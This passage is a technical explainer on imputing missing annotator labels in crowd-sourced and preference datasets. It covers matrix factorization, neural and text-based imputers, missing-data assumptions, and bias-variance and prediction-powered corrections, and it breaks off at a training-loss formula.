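# Imputing missing annotator labels in preference data: when it helps and when it harms the classifiers trained on it

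## Why human judgements are missing and what filling them in means

In statistics, imputation means replacing missing values in a dataset with predicted ones. In machine learning, the missing values are often human judgements. Developers pay annotators to decide whether a comment is offensive, how polite a request sounds, or which of two chatbot answers is better, then train classifiers on those judgements. Hardly any annotator sees every item, so their judgements on the rest are missing. Since at least 2012, researchers have tried filling these gaps by predicting what the annotators would have said. Some classifiers trained on the filled-in data improve, and others get worse.

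Such data fits naturally in an annotation matrix, with one row per item and one column per annotator. Each cell holds the label that the annotator gave the item. In the example below, five invented annotators have marked four comments as offensive (1) or not (0). A question mark means that nobody collected that judgement.

| | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Dev | Ema |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comment 1 | 1 | 1 | ? | 0 | ? |
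| Comment 2 | ? | 0 | 0 | ? | 0 |
| Comment 3 | 1 | ? | 0 | ? | 1 |
| Comment 4 | ? | 0 | ? | 1 | 1 |

Twelve of the twenty cells hold a label. Most real matrices are far emptier.

### Where the gaps come from

Human judgements are missing mainly because labels are expensive and slow to collect. Dataset creators therefore often give each annotator only a small share of the items, as *Annotation Imputation to Individualize Predictions* (Lowmanstone, Wan and colleagues, 2023) explains. *Crowd Labeling*, a survey by Muhammadi, Rabiee and Hosseini (2013), describes the constraint as a fixed budget of $B$ labels for a matrix of $N$ items and $R$ annotators. The share of filled cells is then $B/(NR)$. Recruiting a larger and more varied crowd on the same budget adds columns without adding labels, so a smaller share of the matrix is filled.

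The Politeness dataset, introduced in *A computational approach to politeness with application to social factors* (Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, Sudhof and colleagues, 2013), is a typical case. Crowd workers used a slider from "very impolite" to "very polite" to rate requests that Wikipedia editors had sent one another. Each worker read requests in batches of 13, and five workers rated each request. The Wikipedia part had 219 annotators, so each request's row in the label matrix has only 5 filled cells, or 2.3%. Completing the matrix means predicting about 928,000 judgements from fewer than 22,000 real ones.

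The gaps also follow a pattern, because the same five people rated all 13 requests in a batch. The average annotator did seven or eight batches, and so shares items with at most about 30 of the 218 others. Any method that predicts one person's labels from those of similar people has to rely on these small overlaps.

Search evaluation produces even sparser tables. *Inferring Missing Relevance Judgments from Crowd Workers via Probabilistic Matrix Factorization* (Jung and Lease, 2012) used a 2010 dataset in which 762 workers judged whether documents were relevant to search queries. The workers made 89,624 judgements on 19,033 query–document pairs, filling only 0.6% of the 14.5 million cells in the matrix of workers and pairs.

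*Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2026) gathers 46 English datasets, a few of which have no missing labels. The table compares one of these, HS-Brexit, with the two matrices just described and three others from the 2023 paper.

| Dataset | Judgement | Items | Annotators | Labels per item | Cells filled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HS-Brexit | hate speech | 784 | 6 | 6 | 100% |
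| SChem | how widely people hold a moral belief | 400 | 100 | 50 | 50% |
| GHC | hate speech | 27,538 | 18 | 3–4 | about 20% |
| Politeness | politeness | 4,338 | 219 | 5 | 2.3% |
| 2010 relevance set | relevance to a query | 19,033 | 762 | 4.7 | 0.6% |
| Sentiment | positive or negative tone | 14,070 | 1,481 | 4–5 | 0.3% |

Imputation is a very different operation at the top and bottom of this table, because it adds one predicted label per real label in SChem and more than 300 in Sentiment.

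### Why a gap costs more when people may validly disagree

Muhammadi and colleagues work within the older view of annotation, on which each item has one true label and annotators report it with errors. Collecting several labels per item lets the errors cancel. If each of $2L+1$ annotators is independently right with probability $\alpha$ on a yes-or-no question, the majority is right with probability

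$$q=\sum_{k=0}^{L}\binom{2L+1}{k}\alpha^{2L+1-k}(1-\alpha)^k .$$

At $\alpha = 0.7$, a single annotator is right 70% of the time, a majority of three 78%, and a majority of five 84%. A missing label lowers accuracy a little, but the annotators are interchangeable here, so a label from anyone equally accurate could replace it.

Suppose instead that 60% of a population finds a comment offensive, 40% does not, and neither group is mistaken. With $\alpha = 0.6$, the same formula gives only a 68% chance that the majority vote of five randomly drawn annotators matches the population's majority view. In about 8% of draws, all five say "offensive" and the data contain no labels from the other 40%. In this setting, each missing label is one person's opinion, and another annotator's label cannot substitute for it.

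The Politeness ratings suggest how common such items are. Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues sorted the Wikipedia requests into quarters by average score and checked how often all five raters agreed on whether a request was polite or impolite. All five agreed on 62% of the requests in the least polite quarter and 51% in the most polite, but on only 8% and 3% in the two middle quarters. Five different raters might well have reached a different verdict on a request in the middle quarters.

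Some disagreement is still error. Some crowd workers rush through the task for the money, and the Politeness set excludes people whose ratings looked uniform or random. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of models of disagreement, describes methods that treat disagreement as structured signal instead of noise, but nothing in a matrix of labels marks which disagreements are signal and which are errors. An imputer (a method that predicts the missing labels) that smooths away errors can therefore also smooth away minority opinions.

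Jung and Lease filled gaps for a different reason. They were concerned that a few very active workers decided most of the consensus labels, and they wanted every worker to have some influence. They were not worried about losing opinions, because their relevance judgements could be checked against experts.

### What a classifier may have to predict

A classifier can be trained on an annotation matrix to predict any of three targets. The *individual label* is what one named annotator would say about an item. The *soft label* is the share of annotators who gave each possible label. The *majority label* is the one that most annotators gave. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (2025), the report of a research competition on learning from disagreement, scores soft labels and individual labels as separate tasks. *Bridging the Gap* (2025) calls majority labels "aggregated" hard labels and individual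 labels "disaggregated" hard labels.

The distinction matters because the same imputation can improve one target and damage another. In the small matrix, for example, Ana and Ben found Comment 1 offensive, Dev did not, and Chloe and Ema never saw it. If Chloe would have labelled it 0 and Ema 1, the true soft label is 60% offensive, while the three collected labels give 67%.

An imputer that always predicts the majority view fills in 1 for both Chloe and Ema. The majority label stays correct, but the soft label becomes 80% instead of the true 60%, and Chloe's label is wrong. A different imputer predicts 1 for Chloe and 0 for Ema, which gives the correct soft label even though both individual labels are wrong. This imputer works for someone who wants soft labels, but someone building a model of Chloe would be better off leaving her label missing.

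The choice of training target matters even without imputation. In a study of sexism detection in Arabic comments, *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) reports that training on soft or individual labels had a greater effect on where predictions matched the annotators than on how closely they matched overall. A single average score can miss this kind of change.

### Ratings, choices and reward models

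Preference data record what particular people judge or prefer, mainly in two forms. A rating gives a value to a single item, as the politeness slider does. A pairwise choice records which of two responses to the same prompt a person prefers. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes a choice as a triple $(x, y^+, y^-)$ of prompt, preferred response and rejected response, and notes that "two reasonable annotators may disagree" about it. Both forms fit an annotation matrix. For choices, each row is a prompt with its two candidate responses, and each cell records the preferred one.

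Pairwise choices are the usual raw material for a reward model, which is a model trained on human choices to score responses. Developers then use the scores to train a language model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the standard recipe: take a language model, replace its text output with a single number $r(x,y)$, and fit that number with the Bradley–Terry model of choice,

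$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))}} .$$

Equal scores give each option a 50% chance of being chosen, and a one-point lead gives the higher-scoring option a 73% chance. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

This formula has no term for the annotator. If 60% of people prefer one response and 40% the other, the best-fitting scores differ by about 0.4, but the model cannot represent who was in the 40%. At most, it can recover the 60/40 split as a soft label. Developers lose even that when they reduce the votes to a majority label before training, because a narrow majority then counts as much as a unanimous vote. For reasons like these, *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) argues for releasing each annotator's preferences.

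In many preference datasets, the rows are almost empty. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) presents its own dataset, Community Alignment, as the first in which several annotators judged the same prompt. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, and the median annotator completed 26 conversations, compared with 6 in the earlier PRISM dataset. The claim to be first needs some qualification because HelpSteer2, a set of rated responses, drew on five annotators. Its creators initially published only the mean scores but added the individual ratings later. Until then, outsiders lacked those ratings for a reason unrelated to the cost of labelling.

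### Four ways to treat an empty cell

The simplest option is to leave the cell empty. In *masked training* the classifier predicts a label for every cell, but the loss, the measure of error that training reduces, counts only the cells with a real label. Write $o_{ij}=1$ if annotator $j$ labelled item $i$ and $0$ if not, $y_{ij}$ for the real label, $\hat y_{ij}$ for the prediction and $\ell$ for the penalty on a wrong prediction. Then

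$$L_{\text{masked}}=\frac{\sum_{i,j} o_{ij}\,\ell(\hat y_{ij},y_{ij})}{\sum_{i,j} o_{ij}} .$$

Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran use masked training in *Dealing with Disagreements* (2021), with one shared text encoder and a small separate output layer for each annotator. The trained model predicts every annotator's label for a new text and takes the majority. Masked training therefore also yields guesses about missing judgements, but it never uses them as training targets.

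*Completing the dataset first* does use them. An imputer predicts every missing label, and a second model trains on the completed dataset as if people had supplied all of it. Lowmanstone and colleagues, in their 2026 paper, keep each real label and write predictions only into the empty cells. Jung and Lease go further and overwrite the real labels with inferred ones as well. If real labels stay in place and all cells count equally, the loss splits into two parts,

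$$L_{\text{completed}}=d\,L_{\text{masked}}+(1-d)\,L_{\text{imputed}},$$

where $d$ is the share of cells with a real label and $L_{\text{imputed}}$ is the average penalty on the filled-in cells. For Politeness $d$ is 0.023, so nearly 98% of the weight in training falls on the imputer's output.

A third possibility is to *fill in labels during training*. The classifier trains on the real labels together with its own current predictions for the missing ones, and these predictions change as it improves. Singh, Wang and colleagues (2026) outline such a recipe for future work in *Marformer*, a paper on a neural network for predicting missing values. They compare it to expectation–maximization, a statistical procedure that alternates between estimating what is missing and refitting the model.

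Finally, developers can *add AI labels*, which are judgements from a language model or a reward model where no human judged. Many papers call them pseudo-labels. Developers often use them to add new items to the matrix rather than to fill in a particular person's missing judgement. Some developers train on AI labels without correcting them. Others first correct them using a sample of items that have both human and AI labels. If the AI picks the longer answer in 70% of that sample and people do so in 60%, the AI's estimated bias towards longer answers is ten percentage points, and developers can adjust for it on the items that no human judged.

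### Missing at random and not at random

Whether any of these options is safe depends partly on why the cells are empty. Statisticians distinguish three cases, and *Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption* (Marlin, Zemel and colleagues, 2012) applies them to tables of ratings. Let $X$ be the full table of labels, including those nobody collected, and let $R$ record which cells are filled.

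Labels are *missing completely at random* when the pattern of gaps $R$ is independent of the labels $X$, so that $P(R\mid X)=P(R)$. This happens, for example, when a school draws lots to decide which two teachers grade each essay. The gaps can be uneven, with one teacher grading ten times as many essays as another, as long as the school doesn't use the grades to assign the essays.

A weaker condition, confusingly called *missing at random*, allows the pattern of missing labels to depend on the observed labels but not on the missing ones: $P(R\mid X)=P(R\mid X^{\text{obs}})$. For example, if a doctor orders a second test only when the first looks abnormal, the first result is on file and fully explains why some second results are missing. Annotation projects sometimes do the same. The SChem items got their 50 extra labels because the first five annotators had disagreed about them.

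Labels are *missing not at random* when the chance of a gap depends on the missing label itself. Marlin and colleagues studied an example on a Yahoo! music service, where radio listeners chose which songs to rate. Of the listeners they surveyed, 65% said that their opinion of a song affected whether they rated it. 94% said they "very often" rated songs they loved, while 37% said the same of songs they felt neutral about. A missing rating is therefore a hint of indifference, and ignoring that hint biases what a model learns from the ratings that remain.

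Annotation data could have any of the three kinds of missingness. Assigning batches at random would leave gaps that are completely at random, but on the usual crowdsourcing marketplaces workers pick their own tasks, and someone who finds hate speech upsetting may stop early. When researchers delete annotators whose ratings look odd as a form of quality control, the deleted labels are missing because of their values. Singh and colleagues call "completely at random" an unverified assumption for the real annotation data they use, and they note that how missingness depends on the missing values cannot be determined from the observed labels alone. Checking requires new data, such as the ratings Marlin and colleagues collected by asking each listener to rate ten songs drawn at random. High ratings were several times rarer for these songs than for the ones listeners had chosen to rate.

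## How matrix factorization and learned models predict a missing judgement

Most imputers come from recommender systems, which have the same problem of missing ratings. Each customer has rated a few films, and the company wants to predict the other ratings. Collaborative filtering means predicting one person's ratings from other people's. Its simplest form averages the ratings of the people who have agreed most with that person in the past. Matrix factorization, another form, looks for a small number of traits that explain everyone's ratings at once.

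### Probabilistic matrix factorization

Salakhutdinov and Mnih designed probabilistic matrix factorization (*Probabilistic Matrix Factorization*, 2007) for the film ratings that Netflix released for a public competition. About 480,000 users had given 100 million ratings to 17,770 films, filling 1.2% of the user-by-film matrix. Jung and Lease later used the method on their crowd workers' relevance judgements.

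The method gives each annotator $j$ a list of $D$ numbers, $u_j$, and each item $i$ a list of the same length, $v_i$. These numbers are called factors. To predict a label, it multiplies the matching numbers and adds up the results, an operation called the inner product:

$$\hat y_{ij}=u_j\cdot v_i=\sum_{k=1}^{D}u_{jk}v_{ik}.$$

One number in a comment's list might end up reflecting how much swearing the comment contains, and the matching number in an annotator's list how much swearing bothers that person. Nobody chooses these meanings. Fitting starts from arbitrary numbers and adjusts them to make this quantity small:

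$$E=\frac12\sum_{i,j}o_{ij}\,(y_{ij}-u_j\cdot v_i)^2+\frac{\lambda_U}{2}\sum_j\lVert u_j\rVert^2+\frac{\lambda_V}{2}\sum_i\lVert v_i\rVert^2 .$$

The first sum is the squared error on the real labels. Empty cells have $o_{ij}=0$, so they add nothing to it, as in masked training. The other two sums penalize large factors, with strengths set by $\lambda_U$ and $\lambda_V$.

The method is called "probabilistic" because its penalties come from a probability model. Salakhutdinov and Mnih assume that each label equals the inner product plus random noise with variance $\sigma^2$, and that the annotators' factors follow a normal distribution with mean zero and variance $\sigma_U^2$. Given the labels, the most probable factors are those that minimise $E$ with $\lambda_U=\sigma^2/\sigma_U^2$, so the penalty is stronger when the labels are noisier.

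Gradient descent fits the factors by repeatedly adjusting them in the direction that lowers $E$. It finds a local minimum, so different starting points can lead to different factors. Each pass takes time proportional to the number of real labels, which makes the method practical for huge, nearly empty matrices. After fitting, the inner product gives a prediction for every cell, and the imputer fills the empty cells with these predictions.

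An inner product can fall outside the rating scale. For example, an annotator factor of 3 and an item factor of 2 give a prediction of 6, even if the scale stops at 4. Salakhutdinov and Mnih prevent this by rescaling the ratings to run from 0 to 1 and passing the inner product through the logistic function $1/(1+e^{-x})$, whose output always stays between 0 and 1.

### A worked example with one factor

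Three annotators rate three items on a scale from 0 to 4. Annotator 1 has not rated item C, and annotator 3 has not rated item A. With $D=1$, each annotator and each item has a single factor, given in brackets.

| | Annotator 1 (2) | Annotator 2 (1) | Annotator 3 (2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item A (2) | 4 | 2 | ? |
| Item B (1) | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Item C (2) | ? | 2 | 4 |

All three annotators rated item B, giving it 2, 1 and 2, so annotators 1 and 3 appear to rate twice as high as annotator 2. Annotator 2 rated every item and gave A and C twice the rating of B, so A and C appear to deserve ratings twice as high as B's. The factors in the table follow from these two comparisons, and their products match all seven real labels. For both missing labels, multiplying the annotator's factor by the item's factor gives $2\times2=4$.

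Doubling every annotator's factor and halving every item's would leave the products unchanged. The penalties determine the scale, but they also shrink the predictions. With both penalties at 0.1, the strength Jung and Lease chose for their data, the predictions for the two missing judgements are about 3.91 instead of 4. Raising both penalties to 1 lowers the predictions to about 3.15.

Now suppose annotator 1 would actually give item C a 0. Perhaps C mocks the town where annotator 1 grew up, and no other item or annotator has any connection to that town. The seven real labels are unchanged, so the fitting procedure finds the same factors and fills in the same 4, which is wrong by the full width of the scale. The error on the real labels is still zero (before penalties), so it doesn't reveal the mistake. A second factor could represent the town, but the observed labels couldn't determine its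 value.

This limit applies to any method that uses only the table. Candès and Tao (2009), in *The Power of Convex Relaxation*, state that recovering a matrix accurately from a few entries is impossible in general, but becomes possible if the matrix is assumed to have low rank. The rank is the smallest number of factors needed to reproduce the matrix exactly. The example can have rank one if annotator 1's missing rating is 4. If the rating is 0, the rank is at least two, and nobody could have discovered from the observed ratings that the rank-one assumption was false.

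*Exact Matrix Completion via Convex Optimization* (Candès and Recht, 2008) proved that for most $n\times n$ matrices of rank $r$, a uniformly random sample of at least $C\,n^{1.2}\,r\log n$ entries is very likely to determine all the others exactly, where $C$ is a constant and $r$ is not too large. The method picks the matrix with the smallest nuclear norm among those that match the sample, because minimizing this measure of size favours low rank. Human judgements fit this theorem badly because they contain noise, the missing ones may follow a pattern, and nobody knows in advance how many factors are needed to describe people's opinions.

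### When the factors outnumber the labels

On the Politeness dataset, a model with one factor estimates one number for each request and one for each annotator, 4,557 in all. With five factors, it estimates more numbers than there are labels. Jung and Lease tested 10, 30 and 50 factors on a larger dataset and chose 30, which required estimating almost 594,000 numbers from 89,624 judgements.

Such a model could reproduce every real label and still predict the missing ones badly. The penalties prevent this, but how well depends on their strength. Salakhutdinov and Mnih tested the effect of penalty strength on Netflix ratings held out of training. They measured the root-mean-square error (RMSE), which is the square root of the average squared error. With ten factors and no penalty, the RMSE fell to 0.9258 and then climbed steeply as training continued. A penalty that was too strong left it at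 0.9430. The best result, 0.9197, came from a version that adjusted its penalties automatically during training.

The penalties matter most for people who have given few ratings. Those ratings do little to outweigh the penalties, so the person's factors stay close to the average user's and the predictions stay close to each film's average rating. On a smaller sample of the Netflix data, Salakhutdinov and Mnih's basic method did no better for users with fewer than five ratings than predicting every film's average. Similarly, a column filled in for an annotator who has labelled few items may mostly repeat the consensus and contain little of that person's opinion.

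Salakhutdinov and Mnih improved predictions for these users by also taking into account *which* films a person had rated. In one test, they used only the list of films each of 50,000 new users had rated, without the ratings. The RMSE was 1.0510, against 1.0726 for predicting film averages. The lists helped because people choose what to watch and rate. If a project assigns its batches at random, the list of items an annotator has labelled is unrelated to the annotator's views.

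With enough labels, the factors can capture real differences between people. In *Discovering Attribute Shades of Meaning with the Crowd*, Kovashka and Grauman (2015) asked workers whether words such as "open" or "formal" applied to pictures of shoes, and whether words such as "cluttered" applied to scenes. Workers could interpret a word differently, for example by taking "open" to mean open at the toe or open at the heel. About 195 workers per word each labelled 50 pictures. Kovashka and Grauman factorized the labels with Salakhutdinov and Mnih's method, but used the factors to group the workers instead of to predict missing labels. The groups agreed well with the reasons workers had written for their labels.

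### Replacing the inner product

The inner product limits the preferences that a few factors can represent. Suppose three comments have values 0, 1 and 2 on a single bluntness factor, and an annotator likes moderate bluntness best. If the annotator's factor is $u$, the predicted ratings are $0$, $u$ and $2u$, which can rise or fall steadily but cannot peak in the middle.

*Kernel matrix factorization* keeps the lists of factors and replaces the inner product with another measure of similarity, called a kernel. Lowmanstone and colleagues tried three kernels in their 2023 paper. The linear kernel is the ordinary inner product, and the sigmoid kernel squeezes the inner product into a fixed range. The radial basis function kernel depends on the distance between the two lists:

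$$\hat y_{ij}=a+c\,e^{-\gamma\lVert u_j-v_i\rVert^2},$$

where $a$ is the lowest rating, $c$ is the width of the scale and $\gamma$ controls how quickly the rating drops with distance. On a 0-to-4 scale with $\gamma=1$, an annotator at position 1 gets predictions of about 1.5, 4 and 1.5 for the three comments, which is the peak that the inner product could not produce. Lowmanstone and colleagues chose the kernel, the penalty and the number of factors (between 1 and 32) by hiding 5% of the labels and keeping whichever combination predicted them with the lowest RMSE.

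*Neural collaborative filtering*, or NCF, learns the combining step from data. He, Nie and colleagues (2017), in *Neural Collaborative Filtering*, join the annotator's list and the item's list end to end and feed the result through several layers of a neural network:

$$z_1=\begin{bmatrix}u_j\\ v_i\end{bmatrix},\qquad z_{l}=\max(0,\;W_l z_{l-1}+b_l),\qquad \hat y_{ij}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-h\cdot z_L}} .$$

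Training adjusts the lists and the network's weights $W_l$, $b_l$ and $h$ together. The network's only inputs are the identities of the person and the item, so it has no more information than ordinary factorization. Ordinary factorization is a special case of the general framework, in which the first layer multiplies the matching factors and the output layer adds the products with equal weights.

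He and colleagues justify the change with an example of four users. Based on the items they have in common, user 4 is most similar to user 1, then user 3, then user 2. With two factors, however, any position that puts user 4 nearest to user 1 also puts user 4 nearer to user 2 than to user 3. Adding factors would solve the problem, but He and colleagues warn that it can cause overfitting when data are sparse.

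The original method of He et al. also has to be changed for annotations, so that it trains only on real labels. They worked with clicks, where a 1 means that someone interacted with an item, and they trained the network on a sample of the empty cells as if these were zeros. In a table of hate-speech labels, that would treat annotators who were never asked about an item as if they had seen no hate speech in it.

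The extra flexibility of a learned model probably doesn't improve predictions much. *Neural Collaborative Filtering vs. Matrix Factorization Revisited* (2020) compared a learned network with a carefully tuned inner product, and the inner product performed much better. It recommends the inner product unless the dataset is large or the lists of factors are very short, and most annotation matrices are small. Lowmanstone and colleagues got lower errors on hidden labels from NCF than from kernel factorization in all six of their datasets, but they tested rather basic versions of both. They also chose NCF's settings by its error on the training labels, which favours large models. They allowed up to 128 factors per annotator, although the average Politeness annotator had given 99 labels.

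### Imputers that read the text

Multitask, Davani and colleagues' masked-training model from *Dealing with Disagreements*, takes the text of the item as its input. Its shared encoder is BERT, a language model trained beforehand on a large body of text, which converts a comment into a list of 768 numbers, $h_i$. Each annotator's output layer, with weights $W_j$ and $b_j$, then converts those numbers into a probability for each possible label:

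$$p_{ij}=\text{softmax}(W_j h_i+b_j).$$

The softmax function makes the probabilities positive and sum to one. The loss for a real label is the cross-entropy, $-\log p_{ij}(y_{ij})$, which is small when the model gives a high probability to the label the annotator chose. Training on each real label updates the shared encoder and the output layer of the annotator who gave it. Lowmanstone and colleagues impute missing labels by taking the model's output for each annotator on the items that annotator never saw.

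The structure resembles matrix factorization, with $h_i$ in place of the item's factors and $W_j$ in place of the annotator's. But $h_i$ is computed from the comment's text, whereas matrix factorization infers $v_i$ from the few labels the item received. One annotator's labels can therefore inform predictions for another who labelled similar comments, even if they share no items. Using the text would also help with annotator 1's hidden dislike if annotator 1 had labelled other comments about the same town. If C is the only comment about the town, the text model has no evidence of the dislike either.

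Sharing the encoder saves time and improves predictions. On the hate-speech dataset GHC, which has 18 annotators, Davani and colleagues also trained a separate BERT model for each annotator. That took 158 minutes per training run, compared with 22 for Multitask. On individual labels, the separate models had an F1 score of 60.9 and Multitask had 63.2. F1 combines the share of flagged comments that were hateful with the share of hateful comments that the model flagged.

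However, an output layer needs a fair number of labels from its annotator. For Politeness, with its 25-point scale, each layer would contain 19,225 weights, to be learned from about 99 labels. In the GoEmotions dataset, 82 annotators marked emotions in Reddit posts. Fear applied to only 1.6% of the posts that an average annotator saw, and six annotators had fewer than 100 training labels. Some annotators had no positive example of a given emotion, and an output layer trained only on "no" will fill every gap with "no". When Davani and colleagues used all 82 annotators, Multitask predicted the majority label better than an ordinary classifier for two of six emotions. With only the 53 annotators who had given more than 1,000 labels, it did better for four. The scores overlapped too much for either count to be strong evidence, but one would expect Multitask to do better with more labels per annotator.

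Davani and colleagues suggested grouping annotators who tend to agree and giving each group one output layer. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) tried this and reports better results than either majority labels or one model per annotator. But when such a model is used to fill in missing labels, it predicts the same label for everyone in a group, so it loses the differences between members.

A general-purpose language model can predict a missing judgement without any fitting. Ignatev, Li and colleagues (2025), in *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025*, put examples of an annotator's earlier labels into the prompt and asked the model how that person would label a new item. They found that this predicts individual labels effectively, and that combining the predictions gives competitive soft labels. The results depend on the model and on which examples go into the prompt, and Ignatev and colleagues compared several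 ways of choosing the examples.

Some recent imputers are general models for tables. Lowmanstone and colleagues (2026) use one that predicts a target column from the other columns. To predict Ana's labels, they keep the rows that Ana labelled and use the other annotators' labels as inputs. By default, gaps in those inputs are filled with the column's average, which is itself a crude imputation. In a matrix as sparse as Politeness, only 4 of the 218 other annotators have labelled any given request, so averages would make up 98% of the input. Singh and colleagues train the Marformer by hiding 15% of the real ratings at a time and predicting them from the rest.

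### New items and new annotators

Filling in an existing matrix is the easiest case, because every item and every annotator already has some labels. The methods differ more when the item or the annotator is new.

| Imputer | What it sees | New item without labels | New annotator without labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilistic or kernel factorization | the table | a default, such as the annotator's average | a default, such as the item's average |
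| NCF with identities only | the table | no useful prediction | no useful prediction |
| Multitask | the table and the text | a prediction for every known annotator | no output layer for this person |
| Prompted language model | the text and chosen examples | a prediction for any annotator with examples | a general guess |

The defaults in the first row depend on a common addition to factorization, a separate offset for each annotator and each item. The offsets record that one person rates harshly or that one comment is widely disliked, and they still apply when the factors are zero. He and colleagues mention these offsets as a well-known improvement. They also point out that NCF could take descriptions of people and items as input instead of identities alone, which would let it handle new people or items.

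A few labels are enough to place a new annotator in a factorization, because the item factors can stay fixed while the method fits only the new annotator's factors. In the worked example, a fourth annotator who gives item B a 1 gets a factor of 1 and a predicted rating of 2 for both A and C, if penalties are ignored. One rating determines all of this annotator's predicted ratings, which is reasonable only if a single factor explains all the differences between annotators.

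New text is the harder obstacle in practice. A content filter has to label comments that no annotator has seen, and matrix factorization cannot do this because it uses only the table of existing judgements. It can therefore only prepare the training data, and a separate text classifier has to be trained on the completed matrix.

### Why squared error favours the middle of the scale

Suppose that the real labels leave two possibilities for an empty cell: the annotator would say 0 or 4, with equal probability. The expected squared error of filling in the value $c$ is

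$$\tfrac12(0-c)^2+\tfrac12(4-c)^2=(c-2)^2+4 .$$

The expected error has its minimum of 4 at $c=2$, a label that the annotator never gives. Filling in 0 or 4, the labels that the annotator might give, doubles the expected error to 8.

The annotator need not be undecided for this to happen. Annotator 1 may be certain about item C, while half of the people with similar records said 0 and the other half said 4. The uncertainty then lies in the data, but the arithmetic is the same. In general, for an unknown label $Y$,

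$$\mathbb E\big[(Y-c)^2\big]=\operatorname{Var}(Y)+\big(\mathbb E[Y]-c\big)^2 ,$$

so the best fill is always the expected label given what the imputer has seen. The penalties in matrix factorization add their own pull towards average predictions, but this effect would remain with no penalties and unlimited data. Choosing an imputer's settings by RMSE, as Lowmanstone and colleagues did for NCF and kernel factorization, rewards the same behaviour.

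A middle value can also have its own meaning. On the SChem scale, 0 means that almost nobody holds a moral belief, 2 means that it is controversial, and 4 means that it is universal. If 100 missing annotators would split evenly between 0 and 4, a model fitted with squared error can predict a 2 for each of them. The average rating is then correct, but the soft label puts all its weight on "controversial", which none of them would have chosen. Lowmanstone and colleagues say that this convergence on similar values is a likely reason their completed datasets varied less than the originals.

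With cross-entropy loss, Multitask can assign 50% probability to a rating of 0 and 50% to a rating of 4 instead of predicting a rating in the middle. But filling each cell with a single label can still distort an annotator's pattern of judgements. If an annotator would call 30% of a certain kind of comment offensive, and the imputer cannot tell which 30%, choosing the more probable label marks every comment of that kind as inoffensive. Drawing labels at random from the predicted probabilities would preserve the 30% rate on average, but it would lower the expected share of correct cells from 70% to 58%. An imputer selected for accuracy on individual cells will therefore always choose the most probable label, even where random draws would give a better soft label.

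## When imputed labels can help a classifier in theory

Real labels accurately record what a person thinks, but there are few of them. Imputation adds many more at little cost, though the added labels may be systematically wrong. Statisticians call this a trade-off between bias and variance. Bias is the part of an estimate's error that stays the same on average, however many labels there are. Variance measures how much the estimate changes by chance from one sample of labels to the next. The expected squared error is the squared bias plus the variance.

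The simplest case is estimating a single number. Suppose that Chloe, one of the invented annotators from the opening example, would find half of the comments in a large collection offensive, and that she has labelled 20 of them, chosen at random. One yes-or-no label has a variance of $0.5\times0.5=0.25$, so the average of 20 labels has an expected squared error of $0.25/20=0.0125$. Now suppose an imputer predicts her labels for 1,000 other comments. The average of these predictions has a variance of only $0.25/1000=0.00025$, but its squared error also includes the square of the imputer's bias $B$:

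$$B^2+0.00025<0.0125\quad\text{when}\quad |B|<0.11 .$$

An imputer that marks 58% of comments as offensive therefore gives a better estimate of Chloe's 50% than her own 20 labels do, and one that marks 65% gives a worse estimate. If she had labelled 200 comments, the squared error of her own estimate would be 0.00125, and the imputer would give a better estimate only if its bias were below about 0.03. So imputation can help most with annotators who have few labels, but their labels are also the hardest to predict.

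Keeping the 20 real labels in the completed dataset barely changes this. Fisch, Deutsch and colleagues (2026) note in *CollabEval* that a plain average of $n$ real and $N$ imputed labels keeps a share $N/(N+n)$ of the imputer's bias. In this example, that share is 98%.

The calculation assumes that the imputer was fixed before anyone saw Chloe's 20 labels, which is true of a language model trained on other data. A matrix factorization fitted to those labels violates this assumption because its predictions reflect whatever was unusual about the sample.

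A classifier effectively has to estimate many such rates, one for each kind of comment. An imputer can have no bias overall and still be 20 points too high on sarcasm and 20 points too low on swearing. These errors would cancel out in an estimate of Chloe's overall rate, but a classifier trained on the imputed labels would learn both.

### Correcting the imputer with real labels

Developers can also use real labels to correct the imputer, as in the earlier example of an AI that favours longer answers. Suppose the imputer marks 62% of the 1,000 other comments as offensive. On the 20 comments Chloe labelled, it marks 60% as offensive and she marked 50%, so its rate is ten points too high. Subtracting ten points from 62% gives a corrected estimate of 52%.

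Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced this method in 2023 as prediction-powered inference. Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference*, write it as

$$\hat\theta=\frac1N\sum_{\text{unlabelled}}f(x_i)+\frac1n\sum_{\text{labelled}}\big(y_i-f(x_i)\big),$$

where $f(x_i)$ is the imputer's prediction for item $i$ and $y_i$ is the real label. If the labelled items are a random sample, any bias in the first average cancels in expectation against the second. The estimate is therefore unbiased even if the imputer is terrible.

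A poor imputer can still increase the variance, because the correction is estimated from only 20 comments. If the imputer marks half of all comments as offensive and agrees with Chloe on 90% of them, the difference $y_i-f(x_i)$ has a variance of 0.1. The squared error is then $0.1/20+0.25/1000$, or about 0.005, which is less than half the error from using her real labels alone. At 60% agreement, the squared error is about 0.02, so it would be better to ignore the imputer. The break-even point in this example is about 75% agreement.

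A weight $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 can limit the damage by shrinking the imputer's influence. With enough real labels, the version with the best weight is never worse than real labels alone. But the weight also has to be estimated from the real labels, which is a problem in small samples. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2026) shows that, for normally distributed data and an unlimited supply of predictions, the method beats using $n$ real labels alone only if the correlation between predictions and real labels is above $1/\sqrt{n-2}$, which is 0.24 for 20 real labels and 0.58 for five. Using the same labels to choose the weight and compute the estimate also introduces some bias. Splitting the labels into two halves avoids this bias but raises the threshold for 20 labels to 0.35.

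### The same correction in training

To train a classifier, developers can apply the correction to the loss instead of to an average label:

$$L(\theta)=L_n(\theta)+\lambda\big(L_N^f(\theta)-L_n^f(\theta)\big).$$

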